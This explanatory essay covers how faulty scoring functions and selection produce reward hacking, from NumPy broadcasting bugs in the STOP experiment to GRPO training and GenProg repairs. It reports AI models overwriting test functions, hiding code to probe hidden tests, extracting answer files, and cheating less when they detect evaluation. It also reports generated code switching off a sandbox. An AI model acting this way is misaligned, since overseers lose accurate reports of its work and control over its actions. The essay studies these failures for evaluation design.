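The fault here is in the data, and the scoring code works correctly. Checking that the score is in the right range wouldn't reveal the fault, because 1 is a legitimate value of R². Amini noticed it only because a perfect fit to noisy data made no sense.

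The same mismatch inside the scoring formula would push R² the other way. A programmer might calculate it by hand as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of y from its mean).

Suppose the 50 predictions are all correct but arrive in a column, while the true values are in a flat list. The subtraction then pairs every prediction with every true value, giving 2,500 differences. The sum of squared errors, which should be 0, instead equals 2n times the total sum of squares in the denominator of R². With n = 50, the perfect predictions receive an R² of 1 − 100 = −99.

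## Why the mistake returns a number and not an error

Several things could have stopped the program before it turned the solver's column of predictions into a score of over 1000%. NumPy could have raised an error instead of combining the two arrays, the team could have used a stricter comparison than `==`, and the scoring function could have rejected an accuracy above 1.

### The 2015 dispute over silent broadcasting

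Broadcasting is a deliberate feature of NumPy, so the library raises no error as long as the shapes are compatible. In *Silent Broadcasting considered harmful*, a thread on NumPy's mailing list, Reiterer (2015) asked the developers to reconsider this. NumPy had combined row and column vectors in Reiterer's code, and Reiterer had to search deep into the program to find the cause. Reiterer wanted a warning whenever NumPy broadcast an array, as in Octave, a similar language for numerical work. Alternatively, users could choose to get no warning, one warning, a warning every time, or an error. The default would be no warning, so existing programs would run as before.

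Simon Wood agreed with Reiterer. He argued that adding a row of three numbers to a column of three should produce a warning or an error. Matlab, a commercial language for matrix calculations, raised an error in this case at the time.

Most replies opposed any change. Eelco Hoogendoorn relied on broadcasting in "every other line of code". Charles Harris, one of NumPy's maintainers, compared the proposed warning to "getting into your car and being warned that it has wheels". Matthew Brett pointed out that newcomers, who would need an optional warning most, wouldn't know to turn it on. Sturla Molden feared that a warning would make broadcasting look undesirable and that some manager would then ban it.

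Nathaniel Smith, another NumPy developer, objected that issuing a warning takes a long time compared with a typical array operation, even if the user has switched warnings off, because the program checks that setting too late to save the time. Smith added that even an expression like `2 * arr` relies on broadcasting. Reiterer accepted that these were good reasons to leave things as they were.

The scoring function for noisy parity illustrates Smith's point. To compute the correct labels, it multiplies a table of 120 strings by the 10 bits that mark the secret positions, and NumPy repeats the bits for every row. If NumPy warned about every broadcast, this correct line would trigger a warning on every puzzle, and people reading the log would soon ignore the warnings. If NumPy banned broadcasting, the scoring function would stop before the solver ran.

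Some of the other replies in the thread are less convincing when one of the arrays comes from somebody else's program. Smith (2015) wrote that NumPy users normally keep their vectors one-dimensional, "and then this confusion cannot arise". That is true when the same person writes both arrays. In the parity task, the labels were one-dimensional, but the other array came from a solver that GPT-4 wrote.

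In the scoring line, `np.sum` immediately reduces the 20 by 20 grid to a single number, so no later line receives an array of the wrong shape. In ordinary programs, a grid of that size in place of a list of 20 will often cause an error a few lines later, so Chris Barker's statement that broadcasting errors are usually "found early and easily" is plausible for them.

JAX, a newer array library from Google, has a switch much like the one Reiterer proposed. JAX's *Rank promotion warning* explains that users can allow, report or forbid operations on arrays with different numbers of dimensions, because silent stretching can hide a shape mistake. Forbidding them would block both the comparison of a column with a flat list and the multiplication that produces the labels. The programmer would then have to rewrite the multiplication or apply the setting only to the comparison. The reporting option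 warns on the first occurrence, which in this scoring function would be the harmless multiplication. By default, JAX allows all these operations, as NumPy does.

### A stricter comparison operator

NumPy made the `==` operator stricter in 2023. According to the release notes for version 1.25, comparing arrays of incompatible shapes, such as one with two numbers and one with three, now always raises an error. Earlier versions gave a warning and returned a single False, so a solver that returned 19 predictions for 20 strings would have had no matches and a score of 0.

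This change doesn't affect the comparison of a column of 20 with a list of 20. The new error applies only to shapes that broadcasting can't reconcile. Broadcasting works on these two shapes, so the comparison still produces 400 results in version 1.25.

The same release removed the warning for comparing an array of text with an array of numbers. In that case, `==` now silently returns False for every element, as plain Python does with the spam filter that returns its labels as text.

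### What other functions do with a column

NumPy's functions for software tests do compare shapes. For example, `assert_array_equal` raises an error if two arrays differ in shape or in any element, so a column of correct predictions fails against a flat list of labels.

Single numbers are an exception. According to NumPy's documentation, a single number by default counts as equal to an array if every element has that value. For example, a 2 by 5 array filled with 3s is equal to the number 3. In about 3% of the noisy parity puzzles, all the labels are 0, so a solver could pass this test by returning a single 0. An empty array also counts as equal to any single number, because it has no elements that could differ.

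Since NumPy 1.24, programmers have been able to remove the exception by setting `strict=True`, but the setting is off by default. A related function, `assert_equal`, has the same exception, and NumPy 2.0 added the same setting to it. The setting also requires both arrays to have the same data type, so correct predictions stored as decimals would fail against labels stored as whole numbers.

These functions only pass or fail an answer, while the parity task needs the share of correct labels. Many programmers compute that with `accuracy_score` from scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library. As of August 2026, its source code in *sklearn/metrics/_classification.py* compares predictions and labels with `==` and takes the average, much like the one-line version with `np.mean`. But first it flattens columns into lists and raises an error if the two inputs have different lengths, if either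 is empty, or if one contains text labels and the other whole numbers.

The following table compares the original scoring line with these two functions on a current version of NumPy. As before, there are 20 labels in a flat list, eight of them 1s.

| Predictions | Original line | `accuracy_score` | `assert_array_equal` |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat list, all correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | pass |
| column, all correct | 10.4 | 1.0 | error |
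| single row, all correct | 1.0 | error | error |
| 20 by 20 array, correct in every row | 20.0 | error | error |
| a single 0 | 0.6 | error | error |
| flat list with the last prediction missing | error | error | error |

`accuracy_score` scores the column correctly. The single row causes an error because the function treats each row as a prediction and gets one instead of 20.

Some of PyTorch's loss functions, which measure how far a network's predictions are from the targets during training, can return a number but warn that the shapes don't match. In *Using a target size that is different to the input size*, a user passed a column of 32 predictions and a list of 32 targets to one of these functions. PyTorch warned that this "will likely lead to incorrect results due to broadcasting".

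The program keeps running after the warning. In *Warning appearing depending on loss function?*, a user calculated the mean squared error between a 10 by 10 array and a list of 10 targets, and got the warning and a loss of about 42.1. The user wondered why another loss function had accepted the same arrays without a warning. This is probably because some loss functions take a table with one row per example and one column per possible label, so a 10 by 10 array can be correct for them. Both users had older installations, on Python 3.6 and 3.7.

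Ignoring the warning can ruin training. When broadcasting pairs every prediction with every target, the mean squared error is smallest if each prediction equals the average of all the targets. The network then learns to give the same answer for every input, while the loss still falls as it would in a normal run.

In SciPy, a library of scientific functions built on NumPy, the functions that measure the distance between two vectors followed another rule. Bell (2021) explains in *Proposal to deprecate squeeze on distance metric inputs* that they ignored every dimension of size 1, so a row and a column of three numbers matched as if both were flat lists. Bell proposed that SciPy accept only one-dimensional input, because the old rule conflicted with broadcasting. A programmer who knows how one library handles a column therefore can't assume that another handles it the same way.

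### No limit on the returned score

The scoring function could still have rejected the score for being too high. The final version of the paper defines scores as bounded, but the code that Zelikman and colleagues printed for noisy parity doesn't enforce a bound. The function averages the accuracies from the separate puzzles and returns the result. The code for another task, a puzzle about strings of As and Bs, includes a comment that the score lies between 0 and 1, but Python ignores comments. The later stages of the search don't check the score either.

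The printed parity function flattens the predictions, so it can't exceed 1 anyway. In the original version, checking the final average would have caught a solver that returned a column on every puzzle, but it could have missed one that did so only now and then. Suppose that a solver guesses at random on 19 puzzles and returns a flat list each time. On the twentieth, it switches to a different method and returns a column. The flat lists score about 0.5 each and the column about 10, so the average is

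(19 × 0.5 + 10) / 20 = 0.975.

An accuracy of 97.5% is within the valid range, and in this experiment it would have looked like a breakthrough. Only a check on each puzzle's score would have revealed the problem.

### Errors scored as zero

The printed function runs each solver inside an *exception handler*, which is code that takes over when an error occurs. If the solver fails on a puzzle, the handler gives it 0 for that puzzle and the function moves on to the next. If the solver's code can't be loaded, its whole score is 0. The paper's mathematical appendix likewise gives a score of 0 to any program that runs out of time, isn't valid code or stops with an error.

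A search without an error handler would nearly always have crashed early on, because each round made thousands of requests and some would fail. GPT-4's average for a single solver fell from 57.7% to 49.6% once failed attempts counted, so about 14% of the attempts must have failed if each failure scored 0.

The handler treats two similar mistakes very differently. A solver that leaves out one prediction gets 0 even if the other 19 are right, while in the original version a solver that returned all 20 in a column got about 10. Both returned their output in the wrong form, but the search discards the one that caused an error, so the only faulty outputs it keeps are those that fail silently. A stricter library wouldn't change this unless it caught every kind of mistake.

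The handler also discards NumPy's error message, which would have given the two shapes and could have helped a programmer fix the solver quickly. The improver receives only a number, and a 0 for a missing prediction looks the same as a 0 for a syntax error. Unlike the printed code for maximum cut, the printed code for parity doesn't display the error message, though the real function may have logged it.

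An exception handler works well if the scoring function first turns bad output into an error. The code for the puzzle about As and Bs does this by requiring the answer to be a string of the right length with no letters other than A and B. Any other answer raises an error, and the handler correctly gives it 0.

Without such checks, the zeros can even help to hide an inflated score. If a solver crashes on 18 of the 20 puzzles and returns a column on the other two, the original comparison combined with this handler gives it an average of about

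(18 × 0 + 2 × 10) / 20 = 1.

That is a perfect score for a solver that never returned a single answer in the right form.

### Crashes, plausible scores and impossible scores

When a candidate returns output in the wrong shape, the scoring program may crash, return a wrong score within the valid range, or return a wrong score outside it.

A crash does the least damage. The search may discard a good solver over a trivial mistake, but it doesn't keep a bad one, and the error message can be logged.

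A score outside the valid range does more damage to an unattended search because it beats every legitimate candidate. It is also the easiest to detect, since anyone who looks at it knows that something has gone wrong.

A wrong score within the valid range gives no such sign, so someone would have to look at the output itself to find the mistake. Flattening doesn't always prevent the mistake. On the 20 labels used above, a solver that returns a single 0 still gets 60% from the repaired parity function, because flattening only turns the 0 into a list of length 1, which NumPy stretches as before.

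The episode in the STOP paper was noticed because the score was impossible, so it is weak evidence about how often shape mistakes produced believable scores, in that experiment or in others.

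## How search and training select the faulty score

A program search always favours the candidates with the highest scores, so if a scoring fault inflates the scores of even a few candidates, those candidates can become the usual result. A fault this rare would do little harm if nobody acted on the scores.

### The best of many candidates

Suppose that 1% of the solvers GPT-4 writes return a column, and that a search scores 100 solvers and keeps the best. The chance that none of the 100 returns a column is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Otherwise the batch contains at least one column. A column usually scores around 10 and a flat list can't score more than 1, so the column wins:

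P(a column wins) = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

In general, if a share p of candidates triggers the fault and the search draws N candidates, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

| Share of candidates with the fault | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 3,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 95% |
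| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 26% |

The last column matches the roughly 3,000 requests that the Self-Taught Optimizer made to GPT-4 in each round. Some of those requests were for improvers, and each improver chose among a small batch of solvers. The 95% figure is therefore at best a rough estimate of how often a one-in-a-thousand fault would appear in a round. When the fault did appear, the solver containing it would be chosen from its batch.

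The formula also assumes that the candidates are independent. Solvers that GPT-4 writes for the same prompt probably resemble each other, so columns would tend to cluster. For the same overall rate, clustering makes a batch less likely to contain a column, but a batch that has one is more likely to have several.

Zelikman and colleagues measured how often a different unwanted behaviour, bypassing a sandbox, appeared in generated code. They had GPT-4 write 10,000 improvements to a version of the seed improver that was coded to run programs in a sandbox. A text search found code that switched the sandbox off, or that might run programs outside it, in 0.42% of the improvements. Adding a warning didn't lower the rate, which was 0.46%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. At 0.42%, about a third of batches of 100 improvements would contain at least one such program. The team didn't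 run the programs, so nobody knows whether they would have scored higher than the others.

Once a column has won, only other output of the wrong shape can beat it. The search then ranks faulty programs by a score that has little to do with accuracy. On puzzles whose labels behave like coin flips, a solver that gets every label right scores about 10.5 on average when it returns them as a column. A variation that works out the correct labels but returns the more common one 20 times averages about 11.8, although only about 59% of its labels are right. A long enough search could therefore replace a fully accurate solver with this less accurate one.

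### One inflated score in an average

The Self-Taught Optimizer ranked improvers by their average score on five copies of the parity task. If an improver produces four solvers that score 0.60 and one column that scores 10.4, its average is

(4 × 0.60 + 10.4) / 5 = 2.56.

An improver that produced five perfect solvers would average 1.0 and lose.

The winner may have been lucky, in which case the next round starts from an improver that is no better than the rest. But selection can also favour improvers that trigger the fault more often. If each solver has a 1% chance of producing a column, an improver that tries four solvers on each of the five copies of the task (20 in total) has an 18% chance of getting at least one column. An improver that tries 20 solvers per copy (100 in total) has a 63% chance.

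Trying more solvers is also sensible under a correct scoring function, so someone reading the winning improver's code might see nothing wrong with it. The same is true of a prompt that encourages GPT-4 to use neural networks, which often return columns.

### New puzzles with the same scoring function

Zelikman and colleagues checked their improvers on 50 new puzzles but, as with the spam filter, new examples don't reveal that a solver is returning a column if the same code scores them. A solver that always returns a column averages about 10 on both the old and new puzzles, so it seems to generalise perfectly. Adding more puzzles only makes the estimate of this faulty score more precise.

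New puzzles help if the solver returned a column by chance on one of the old ones and rarely does so otherwise. Exposing a consistent fault requires a second measurement from another source, such as a scoring function that another person wrote independently or someone who reads the predictions.

### A formal definition

The theory of reinforcement learning offers a way to state when a score and a goal conflict. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take two reward functions and a set of policies. They call the reward functions *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

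J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank any two of those policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. A tie under either function doesn't count as opposite orders.

In the parity task, each solver can play the part of a policy, with its true accuracy as one reward and its score as the other. For 20 labels of which eight are 1s, two solvers are enough to show a conflict:

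| Solver | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| flat list, all correct | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| column of zeros | 0.6 | 12 |

The flat list is more accurate and the column scores higher, so the accuracy and the score are hackable.

If the scoring function capped scores at 1, these two solvers would tie, which the definition allows. But a flat list with 19 correct labels would score 0.95 and still rank below the column of zeros.

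Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable pairs of reward functions are very rare. A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. The main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on those policies are equivalent. An open set is, roughly, a policy together with every policy that results from changing its probabilities slightly. The set of all policies contains one, and so does the set of policies whose reward is within some margin of the best.

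One of their examples is a robot that cleans houses. A clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth one point to the owner, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or skip it, with nothing in between, this omission is safe, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the robot's reward while making the result worse for the owner.

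The theorem implies that this changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, which earns one point by either measure. A second robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom. It averages 1.5 points by the owner's measure but 0.5 by its own reward, so the two measures rank the robots in opposite order. One can nearly always find such a mixture by adjusting the probabilities, unless the two rewards are equivalent.

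Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues also state that for any reward function and nearly any finite set of policies, there is a second, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in that theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on one straight line. Two points always lie on a line, so the theorem never applies to a set of two policies. Two non-trivial rewards must then rank those policies either in the same order or, as in the table above, in opposite orders.

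A search over a fixed batch of programs chooses from a finite set. Training a language model is closer to the case in the main theorem, because it adjusts the probabilities of the model's outputs in small steps.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it includes behaviour that would be excellent by the true reward and poor by the proxy even if no training process would ever find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", since the definition doesn't account for how likely a search is to find the conflicting policies. For columns, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N roughly estimates that likelihood.

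### A score that is usually right

If nearly every score is hackable, the definition does little to distinguish good scores from bad ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore start from a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour before anyone optimises the score. They require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

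One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the cars were trained on average speed alone, they blocked the slip roads. This let traffic already on the motorway move freely, while the drivers behind the blocking cars waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.28 to −57.38.

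The definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches, such as a solver returning a column. Suppose that solvers' accuracy has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that returning a column adds 9.5 to a solver's score whatever its accuracy. If one solver in a million returns a column, the correlation between score and accuracy is about 0.995. The scoring function is excellent by that measure, but a search that maximises the score will choose a column if it finds one. If one solver in 100 returns a column, the correlation is only about 0.11, and a simple check on a few hundred solvers would probably reveal the problem.

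Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the true reward must improve when the proxy does:

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and it becomes very large when the new policy often does things the base policy hardly ever did.

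Suppose that training makes the one-in-a-million column the only output. The score rises by about 9.5, or 94.6 standard deviations. But χ² is about a million and the term subtracted is also 94.6, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of zero. The true gain in this example is also zero, because the columns are no more accurate than the flat lists.

As a remedy, the theorem suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward as behaviour moves away from the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the best version of this penalty raised the true reward to −1.15, about halfway from the base policy's result to zero.

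The episode in the Self-Taught Optimizer may or may not be reward hacking under this definition, because Zelikman and colleagues don't give the solver's true accuracy. It was reward hacking if the search replaced solvers that were 61% accurate with a column that was 50% accurate, but not if the column was 90% accurate, even though the reported accuracy was absurd.

### Bug or reward hacking?

A programmer might object that the 1000% accuracy is an ordinary bug. Someone forgot that NumPy broadcasts arrays of different shapes, GPT-4 probably failed to flatten an array, and one line of code would fix the error. On this view, calling it reward hacking wrongly implies intent.

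The objection is right that the cause was a bug in the scoring function, and perhaps another in the solver. The same scoring bug appeared in the code of the PyTorch user whose program reported accuracies of 13.40 and 12.43. There it was only a bug, because the user saw a strange number and asked for help, and no program was kept because of it. But a search uses the score to choose which programs to keep. If the search would not have kept the same program with a correct scoring function, then the faulty score selected it, and that is reward hacking in the sense that Zelikman and colleagues use.

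Researchers have long used the term "reward hacking" in cases where intent is impossible. Skalse and colleagues mention an experiment that used artificial evolution to try to produce a circuit that generated its own oscillating signal. The circuit that evolved instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. It scored well without achieving the goal, although neither evolution nor a circuit can plan to cheat.

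Evaluators who study agents tend to use narrower terms. METR (2026) defines "cheating" on its software tasks as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. It is hard to say whether an accidental column counts as cheating under this definition, because "exploiting" a bug can mean either using it deliberately or just benefiting from it.

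Repairing a faulty scoring line removes the bug, but if a search has already used the line, the programs the search selected remain, along with the later programs it built on them. Someone has to score them again or restart the search from a point before the fault had any effect.

The objection has some force in this case. If the team stopped the run as soon as they saw the number, the search selected nothing, and the episode was a bug that would have become reward hacking if the run had continued.

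### Selection during training

Reinforcement learning shifts the model's output a little at each step instead of selecting a single answer. In GRPO, a common training method, the model answers the same question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

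In a group of 16 solvers where eight score 0.5 and eight score 0.7, the better ones correctly get +1 and the worse ones −1. If one of the better solvers is replaced with one that returns a column and scores 10.4, the new solver gets about +3.9, those at 0.7 get about −0.2 and those at 0.5 get about −0.3. Training then strongly encourages returning a column, discourages the good ordinary solvers as well as the bad ones, and barely distinguishes between the two.

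A believable false score can influence training as much as an impossible one. If 15 solvers score 0.6 and the last one scores 1.0, the last one again gets about +3.9, the same as if it had scored 10.4.

In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on 100 maths word problems with GRPO. The prompt asked for step-by-step working with the final answer inside a pair of tags. One run rewarded only the tags, one rewarded only correct answers, and one rewarded both, with 70% of the weight on correctness. Every 20 steps, a separate check took the last number in each response as the answer and measured accuracy on 50 other problems. The changes over 100 steps were:

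| Reward | Share of responses with tags | Accuracy by last number |
|---|---|---|
| tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| correct answers only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

When the reward depended only on the tags, it rose to its maximum even though the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Most of this happened in the first 20 steps, by which time 96.7% of responses had tags and accuracy was 6%.

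The run that rewarded correct answers had a milder problem. Its reward used a lenient check that accepted a response if the right number appeared anywhere in it, including in the working. In a separate test on 500 responses, this check accepted 192, but a language model judged that 57 of those had a different final answer or none. During training, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points under the lenient check but by only 8 when just the last number in each response was checked, so part of the apparent progress may have come from the way the lenient check read the responses. Each result comes from a single run of a tiny model, so the exact numbers may not mean much, but the collapse in the first run is too large to attribute to the small number of test problems.

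In a larger experiment, a model learned to use a loophole that it had hardly ever used before training. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising job interview questions. They told the model in the prompt that a function named `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but not that a solution could replace this function by defining its own with the same name. Here the model tampers with the scorer rather than producing output that the scorer misreads, but selection works the same way.

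Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, exploitation became more common than correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model passed 79% of the evaluation problems with code that failed the real tests, by using its own test function. It solved another 14% but still replaced the function. The evaluation used several names for the function, so the model hadn't just memorised one. Models trained the same way without the loophole exploited it about 0% of the time.

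If each training step used 256 answers, as the reported batch size suggests, then 80 steps produced about 20,000. Even at the original rate of 0.09%, around 18 of those would have been attempts at the exploit. Because the problems were hard, an exploit would often have been one of the few answers in its group of 16 to earn the main reward, and GRPO reinforces such answers most strongly.

### Rates in current models

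*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models on coding and other tasks and found that all of them exploited flaws in the task specifications. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased the rate of exploitation.

Results for more recent models vary widely. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that its prompts may also affect how often models cheat.

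By December, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had one of the lowest cheating rates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scenarios went beyond coding. In one, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

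The figures for coding alone are older or less certain. According to the summary *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives cheating rates of 37.5% and 20.0% under two conditions on programming problems that have no honest solution. Those rates were the lowest of the models compared. Models probably cheat more on impossible problems than in ordinary work, because an honest attempt can never pass.

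peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks with deliberate temptations to cheat. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But on a programming task with an accidentally weak grader, Fable 5.2 did much of its work outside the function that the grader measured, and tuned its code to the test data. peralice's tentative view is that the model exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and is mainly better at recognising deliberate traps.

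One of peralice's results supports this. Adding a sentence that described an environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audit of the related model Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice, according to the system card (cited in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema complains that the card gives little information about whether this made the model behave better or worse. If it behaved better, low rates of cheating in tests may understate how often such models cheat in normal use.

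None of these figures separately measures how often output has the wrong form. A model that never cheats on purpose can still return an unflattened array by mistake, even when it detects that it is being tested. If candidates exploited a scoring fault at even the lowest rate, 0.8%, a batch of 100 would have a 55% chance of containing at least one that did.

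## Empty, constant and always-equal outputs

Some outputs pass a test without containing an answer. An empty list can pass a test of whether a list is sorted, and a NaN ("not a number") value can pass a test of whether a number is close enough to the right one. These outputs usually score 100% or less, so people are less likely to notice them than an accuracy of 1000%, which a scoring function can produce when it miscounts the matches for a column of 20 predictions.

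### An empty list has nothing out of order

GenProg, first published in 2009, is a program that repairs bugs in other programs. It deletes, copies and moves lines of the faulty code at random, scores each variation by the tests it passes, and builds on the best ones. Weimer (2013), one of its inventors, described in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* how MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program with a bug. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program always output nothing, which passed because an empty output has no items out of order.

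Weimer doesn't show the test, but in Python it could look like this:

`all(a <= b for a, b in zip(output, output[1:]))`

This line goes through each pair of neighbouring items and returns true unless it finds a pair in the wrong order. An empty list has no pairs, so the line returns true. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, gives the same reason for GenProg's success. A list of a thousand zeros would pass too, and checking the length of the output wouldn't exclude it. A correctly sorted list must contain the same items as the original, but the test never compares the output with the input.

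NumPy treats empty arrays in a similar way. Suppose a parity solver filters its predictions and accidentally removes them all, leaving a column with no rows, of shape (0, 1). NumPy can broadcast this against the 20 labels, and the result is an array with no rows and 20 columns. There is no error, and the score depends on how the scoring function summarises zero comparisons:

| Scoring line | Result for a column with no rows |
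|---|---|
| `np.sum(y_hat == y) / n_test` | 0 |
| `np.mean(y_hat == y)` | NaN ("not a number"), with a warning |
| `np.all(y_hat == y)` | True |

The original scoring line from the Self-Taught Optimizer gives the fairest result here because it divides by a fixed number of test strings. The fixed divisor also let the column of 20 score over 1000%.

### Missing files and crashes that pass

Other GenProg tests compared a program's output with a file of trusted output. According to Weimer, one repair deleted the trusted file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues add that, with the file gone, the test function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. The researchers noticed many programs getting perfect scores at once, inspected them and found they were still broken. A sandbox can prevent this kind of tampering, but deleting the file worked only because the test function treated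 a missing reference as a match.

A program that crashes can still pass its tests. When a program ends on a Unix system, the system reports a status number that contains both the program's exit code and the signal that killed it, if there was one. PHP's test software and GenProg's own software decoded this number differently, so a program that always crashed with a memory error counted as passing. Weimer doesn't give the details, but one likely explanation is that some code checked only the exit code, which is 0 after such a crash, the value that normally means success.

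Weimer suggested checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. His examples of bad tests include one that passes any program that finishes within ten seconds and one that passes any program whose output doesn't contain a particular bad string. An empty program passes both because they check only for a sign of failure, not for a correct answer.

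### What GenProg had repaired

Two years after Weimer's talk, Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches (changes to the code) from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the correct output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if it also removed the defect. They also built Kali, a system that can do little except remove functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or making a function return early.

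| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Misread output accounts for the drop from 55 to 18 defects. For the other 37, none of GenProg's reported patches gave the right output, even on the tests that had supposedly approved them. Qi and colleagues traced this to tests that checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0. A patch could pass by making the program exit early with that code, whatever it had printed.

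The drop from 18 to 2 has more to do with tests that covered too few cases. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting some functionality or stopping before it ran. Some deletions removed security checks. In an example from Weimer's talk, GenProg closed a security hole in a small web server by removing the whole feature that contained it, which none of the five tests used.

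Weimer reports that a sixth test led to a high-quality repair of the web server, and that more tests also improved the repair of the sorting program. But when Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches. Better tests can reject false repairs, but they lead to a correct repair only if the search is able to find one.

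False repairs are also easier to find. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two later repair systems and found that each search space typically contained at most one correct patch per defect. Incorrect patches that passed all the tests were typically orders of magnitude more common.

GenProg's inventors have defended some of its deletions. In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues argue that researchers now judge repairs too strictly when they compare them with the fix a human developer wrote. They describe a trial on a web server's past requests, in which a repair that disabled a minor feature made no statistically detectable difference to the replies. This is a reasonable defence of deletions that users never notice, but it is weaker for the patches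 that Qi and colleagues rejected, because they had a test for each patch that it failed.

### Agents that do nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found that one of them, τ-bench, gave credit for empty output. τ-bench puts an agent in the role of a customer service worker for an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should recognise this and refuse, so the benchmark counts the task as solved if the records are unchanged at the end, which is also the case when the agent outputs nothing.

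An agent passes an impossible task if it leaves the records unchanged, which an agent that returns an empty response always does. Since 38% of the airline tasks are impossible, the empty-response agent scores 38% on that part of the benchmark without reading the requests. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. The empty-response agent scores much lower on the shop tasks, because only 6% of them are impossible.

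GPT-4o may still have had some skill despite this comparison. It must have failed some of the impossible tasks, since passing them all would have given it at least 38%, and it probably solved some of the possible ones. But readers can't tell from the total whether an agent carefully refused or never started. To interpret a score of 35%, they also need to know what an empty response would have scored.

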